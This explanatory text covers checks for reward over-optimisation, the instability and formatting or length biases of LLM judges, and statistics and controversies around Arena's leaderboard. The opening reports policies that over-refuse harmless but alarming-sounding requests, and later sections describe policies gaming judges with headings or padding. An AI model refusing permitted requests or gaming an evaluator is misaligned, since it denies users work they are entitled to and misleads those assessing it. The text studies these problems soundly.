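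Averages can hide changes in length and refusals. Suppose answers used to average 400 tokens. If the policy now refuses 10% of requests in 30 tokens and pads the rest to 441, the average is still about 400. The developer should plot the whole distribution of lengths and separately count refusals on harmless requests, including some that sound alarming. A reward model that learned to favour refusals of harmful requests may also favour refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

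A program or answer key scores tasks with checkable answers, so persuasive wording can't raise the score. The tests should cover abilities that the reward didn't train directly, as Amazon did when it tested Rufus-Air on mathematics and instruction following. A stable score shows that training hasn't damaged those abilities, but it is weak evidence of how well the model writes a cover letter.

A developer who saves the policy regularly can easily compare the latest version with earlier ones. In Raychev and colleagues' collapsing run, the gold ratings imply that the version from step 460 would win only about 15% of comparisons with the one from step 320. A hundred prompts would be plenty to detect such a drop. The developer can then go back to the better version, or collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model before continuing.

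## What a benchmark ranking of chat systems can show

A developer can run all of these checks on its own policy, but readers of a public leaderboard see only a list of systems and their scores. How much they can learn from that list depends on the judge, the number of comparisons behind each score, and how each developer chose the version it entered.

### The same answers under different judges

Arena-Hard's individual verdicts are much less stable than its overall scores. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept the answers fixed and varied only the judge. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and from o3-mini, the benchmark's own opponent, on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

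- The judge either used Arena-Hard's criteria or put factual and technical accuracy first.
- It either reasoned before its verdict or gave the verdict alone.
- It either received no description of the task or a description of it as coding help, which was accurate for about half of the prompts.

Yorke ran each version at least twice, with the judge's sampling randomness set to zero. An "outcome" in the table is a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini on one prompt.

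| Judge's instructions | Average score (50 = even) | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that differ on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% |
| Default, with coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% |

Running the default instructions again changed about a fifth of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Asking for the verdict alone lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4 points, from slightly ahead of o3-mini to level with it, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%.

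A one-point change in score can still affect a model's place in a crowded ranking. Yorke scored three identical runs of GPT-4.1 mini by Arena-Hard's own method, alongside the benchmark's published judgments of 27 other models. It came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, with several nearby models within about two points of it.

In an earlier test in May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4 points and changed 35% of outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed 38% of outcomes, about twice as many as rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Two judges can therefore give similar overall scores but differ on which answers were better. The study covered only one pair of systems, so it doesn't show how a whole ranking would change under a new judge. In Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, the order of the models stayed the same when the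 judge changed.

The unstable verdicts also matter when developers use a judge to label preference pairs for a reward model. Rerunning the judge changed the outcome for 43% of the prompts where it had been evenly split, and for about 5% of those where it had a strong preference. Developers can remove many of the least reliable labels by judging each pair twice and dropping the pairs whose outcome changes.

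However, a consistent judge isn't necessarily right. The verdict-only judge was the most repeatable in Yorke's study, partly because it called so many ties. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by having each score the same 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's ratings. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, so the correlations might be different for good answers.

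### Judges with different preferences

Some disagreement between judges is systematic. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content in different forms, so an unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer used headings, lists and other formatting and the other was plain prose. In another 50, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long.

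Soumik reports each bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred one form minus the share in which it preferred the other. If ties count as half a win, a bias of b corresponds to a win rate of 0.5 + b/2, which gives these figures:

| Judge | Win rate of formatted over plain | Win rate of longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% |
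| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% |

A policy that learned only to add headings would gain a lot with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and little with GPT-4o. One that learned only to pad its answers would gain with Llama as the judge and perhaps lose slightly with Claude. Formatting seems to influence readers less than it influences most of these judges. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

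With 50 pairs per test, the margin of error can reach 14 points, so the length results for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The paper's account of length is also inconsistent. According to its list of main claims, all five judges prefer shorter answers, but in its detailed results three clearly prefer longer ones. The formatting result is more reliable because the effects are so large.

Soumik found almost no bias towards the first answer, whereas Liu, Liu and Cohan found that GPT-4o often gave contradictory verdicts when they reversed the order of the answers. Soumik's test differed in that the judges explained their verdicts, could call a tie and compared identical answers, for which a tie is the easy choice.

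Better instructions can help some judges. Soumik had judges score five criteria and reason step by step, showed them each pair of answers in both orders, and counted a tie when the two verdicts differed. This raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

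### Why it helps to train on a reward model that resembles the judge

If judges differ in what they favour, a policy gains an advantage when its reward model happens to favour the same things as the benchmark judge. The size of the advantage follows from the factor e^(r/β) by which training to the optimum scales each answer's probability. If the reward model's score r and the benchmark judge's score j are jointly normal, training raises the judge's average score by

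$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[j] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\,j)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. It is large when answers that score high with the reward model also score high with the judge, whether both scores depend on the quality of the answers or on their use of headings.

Suppose a policy's cover letters vary independently in quality, use of headings and friendliness, each with a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark judge scores a letter as its quality plus half its use of headings. Reward model 1 uses the same formula, and reward model 2 uses quality plus half the friendliness. Training on either reward model moves the policy equally far and improves the letters' quality by 1/β. But the judge's score rises by 1.25/β with reward model 1 and only 1/β with reward model 2.

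With β at 1, the judge would prefer the first policy's letters in 56% of comparisons. Lowering β to 0.5 lets both policies move further and raises this to 62%. The two policies' letters are equally good on average in both cases, so more training increases a lead that doesn't reflect a difference in quality. A judge that favored friendliness instead of headings would reverse the ranking.

Neither Yorke nor Soumik trained a policy, so their studies don't measure how large this advantage is in practice. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that judges somewhat favoured student models trained on the judges' own feedback. A reader can at least ask whether the reward model and the judge come from the same company, or whether one learned from the other's labels. The same reasoning applies to human judges. A reward model trained on Arena's votes will share its voters' preferences, so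 access to those votes is valuable.

### What a gap of 24 points means

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives these ratings on the text leaderboard for the week to 22 November 2026:

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
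| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 |

The first model leads the seventh by 24 points, so voters should prefer it in about 53% of direct comparisons. If the errors in their scores are independent, the gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real, but the win rate could be anywhere from 52% to 55%. Even the 22nd model should win 44% of its comparisons with the first.

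Gaps this small take many votes to detect. Without ties, it takes about 800 direct votes before a 53.4% win rate typically differs from 50% by more than its margin of error. Detecting the 7-point gap between first and second place takes about 9,500. A 500-prompt benchmark would often miss even the difference between first and seventh place. In the next week's *AI大模型周榜*, a newly listed setting of Gemini 4 Neon was third with a score of 1512, the same as the model in fourth, so places alone don't show how close two models are.

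Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index earlier in November. The index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so a model rises on it by solving harder tasks. Arena's text rating depends instead on which answers visitors prefer when they submit their own requests. Fable 5.2 has the same text rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February.

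Both results can be right. If two models handle most everyday requests equally well, voters choose between them mostly on tone and presentation, and the stronger model's advantage appears only on hard requests. For example, if a tenth of the prompts are hard, and a model wins 85% of comparisons on those and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 53.5%. Roughly that win rate separates first and seventh place, but someone who mostly sends hard requests would notice a large difference.

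Arena's other leaderboards show how much rankings depend on the type of request. On web development, where users compare working pages, IT之家 lists Fable 5.2 first with 1824 and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth with 1769, a gap that corresponds to a 58% win rate for Fable. Fable also leads the agent leaderboard by a wide margin. Arena says it bases that leaderboard on users' behaviour in real sessions, such as whether they download the files a model produces or ask it to try again, rather than on votes alone.

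A high rank on the Epoch index doesn't show which system is most useful either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer can enter several private versions of a model on Arena, see how users vote, and release the one with the highest rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice using records of about 2 million comparisons and a sample of comparisons they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding.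 The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

As when a developer picks the best-scoring saved version of a policy, luck raises the published rating even if all the variants are equally good. The highest of ten equally precise ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 11 rating points, so publishing only the best of ten adds about 17 points. The same calculation for other cases gives:

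| Equally good variants | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

In late November 2026, 17 points was more than the distance between third place and tenth.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with variants whose true ratings also differed, around an average of 1200. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty, which don't fit together. In a published reply, Arena correctly objected that the gain depends entirely on how far apart the simulated variants are, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between them, while 50 points from twenty requires only about 27.

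Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It added that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If the published rating combines the 1,000 votes used for selection with 2,000 later ones, a 17-point gain from luck shrinks to about 6 points.

Arena also argued that any larger increase must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is partly right. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 11. The variant with the highest measured rating will then appear about 35 points better than the average one, with about 27 of those points real and 8 due to luck. A competitor that enters only one version gets neither gain. Even the real gain only means that Arena's voters prefer the variant,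 which may not be better for anyone else.

### The test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself, entering the same version of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

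Arena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Each interval extends about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because Singh and colleagues only had to show that noise can move a model past several competitors, since a developer who sees both ratings can publish the higher one. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so part of it is probably real.

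### Who gets the tests, the votes and the prompts

The two sides also disagreed about whether every developer had the same opportunities. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

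Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. They estimate that 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. An earlier version of the claim gave only the figure for fully open-source models. Arena objected to it and put the total for open models at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% that the paper's two figures add up to.

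Much of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That may be a good reason, but the practice also gives the most data to the developers who are already ahead.

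Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures that contained 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's prompts. The Arena data did not help on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. Another weakness of the experiment is that conversations from any other popular chat site might have helped almost as much, since the rest of the training data covered mathematics, code, instruction following and several languages. MMLU scores don't rule this out, because MMLU doesn't test how well a model writes or gives advice.

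Some benefit in live votes is still likely, because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues' models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The prompts also reflect who uses the site. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 released Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A developer who knows this mix can train for it, and can use a reward model trained on the same users' votes to train a policy to give responses they like.

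Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts, while the mix of prompts continues to change. For example, the share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

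### Arena's rules in 2026

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, every developer may test multiple unreleased variants, as capacity allows. Each variant gets its own anonymous name and collects votes until its rating is stable, unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and also shares conversations from the test.

If the developer releases the model, Arena labels its rating "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to apply such a label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every anonymously tested model, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

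Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the results of all private tests and to set a public limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, such as three. The 2026 policy does neither, so a reader still can't tell whether a rating belongs to a developer's only entry or to the best of thirty.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Arena also requires the released model to be the one it tested, and Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case in which the two differed. When Meta announced the model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed this rating to an experimental chat version, which the small print under a chart described as optimised for conversation, but the model that people could download was a different one.

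A few days later, Arena said publicly that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected developers to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons so that people could read the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked around 32nd. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many kinds of custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat.

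In their statements, the two companies agree on the facts and disagree only about whether Meta had disclosed enough. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they did not measure the model that developers could use. The case also shows that a version tuned to voters' preferences can differ greatly from one intended for general use, even when both have the same name.

Under the 2026 policy, a developer who wants a rating published before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until retesting is complete. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

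### Arena as a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, but it now earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena users rate their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Arena's revenue had reached $100 million a year, more than three times its level in December. Arena's chief executive said that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

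Arena has a conflict of interest because its customers care about the results, and it decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. Even if Arena treats every entry alike, its paid analyses may help the companies that can afford them train their models to suit Arena's voters.

However, Arena has a strong commercial reason to keep the rankings fair, because the service is worth buying only while people trust them. The money also helps to pay for collecting votes on a large scale, which academic groups would struggle to fund. Arena has published the code that computes its ratings and part of its data, so outsiders can check the method but can't recompute the whole leaderboard without the unpublished votes. Neither Constantin's report nor Singh and colleagues' study, which predates the service, contains evidence that a payment has changed a rating.

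### Reading and reporting a win rate

A win rate shows only that a particular judge or group of voters preferred one system's answers to another's on a particular set of requests, by roughly the stated margin. If the gap is larger than its margin of error and a judge from an unrelated company also finds it, similar users with similar requests will probably share the preference. Someone choosing a system for legal letters or Python code should check the ranking for that category before trying the top few systems on 20 or 30 of their own requests. When systems are within 20 or 30 rating points of each other, differences in price, speed or privacy will often matter more than the rating.

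A win rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Liu and colleagues' policy scored nearly the same as o3 on creative writing in Arena-Hard, but its answers were useless to the user. A top ranking also doesn't show that a company has the best methods, because the company may have tested more variants than its competitors or had more of the voters' data.

Most of what a reader needs is information that only the developer has. For a policy trained on a reward model, a useful report might look like this invented one:

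| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Result against the starting policy | 57% of comparisons won, with an interval from 53% to 61% |
| Test | 500 prompts, none of them used in training or to choose settings |
| Judge | GPT-4.1, dated version, default instructions, both orders |
| Unchanged reruns | 56%, 57% and 58%, with 20% of outcomes changing between runs |
| Judge from another company | 54% |
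| With length and style control | 55% |
| Reward model | Its name, and whether it learned from the judge's labels |
| Selection | Best of four trained versions, chosen on other prompts |
| Answers per prompt | One |
| Version tested | The same one that users can download |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than the first line alone suggests. Instead of a 7-point gain over an even result, the second judge found a gain of only 4 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 prompts. A few hundred more prompts with the second judge would help settle the question.
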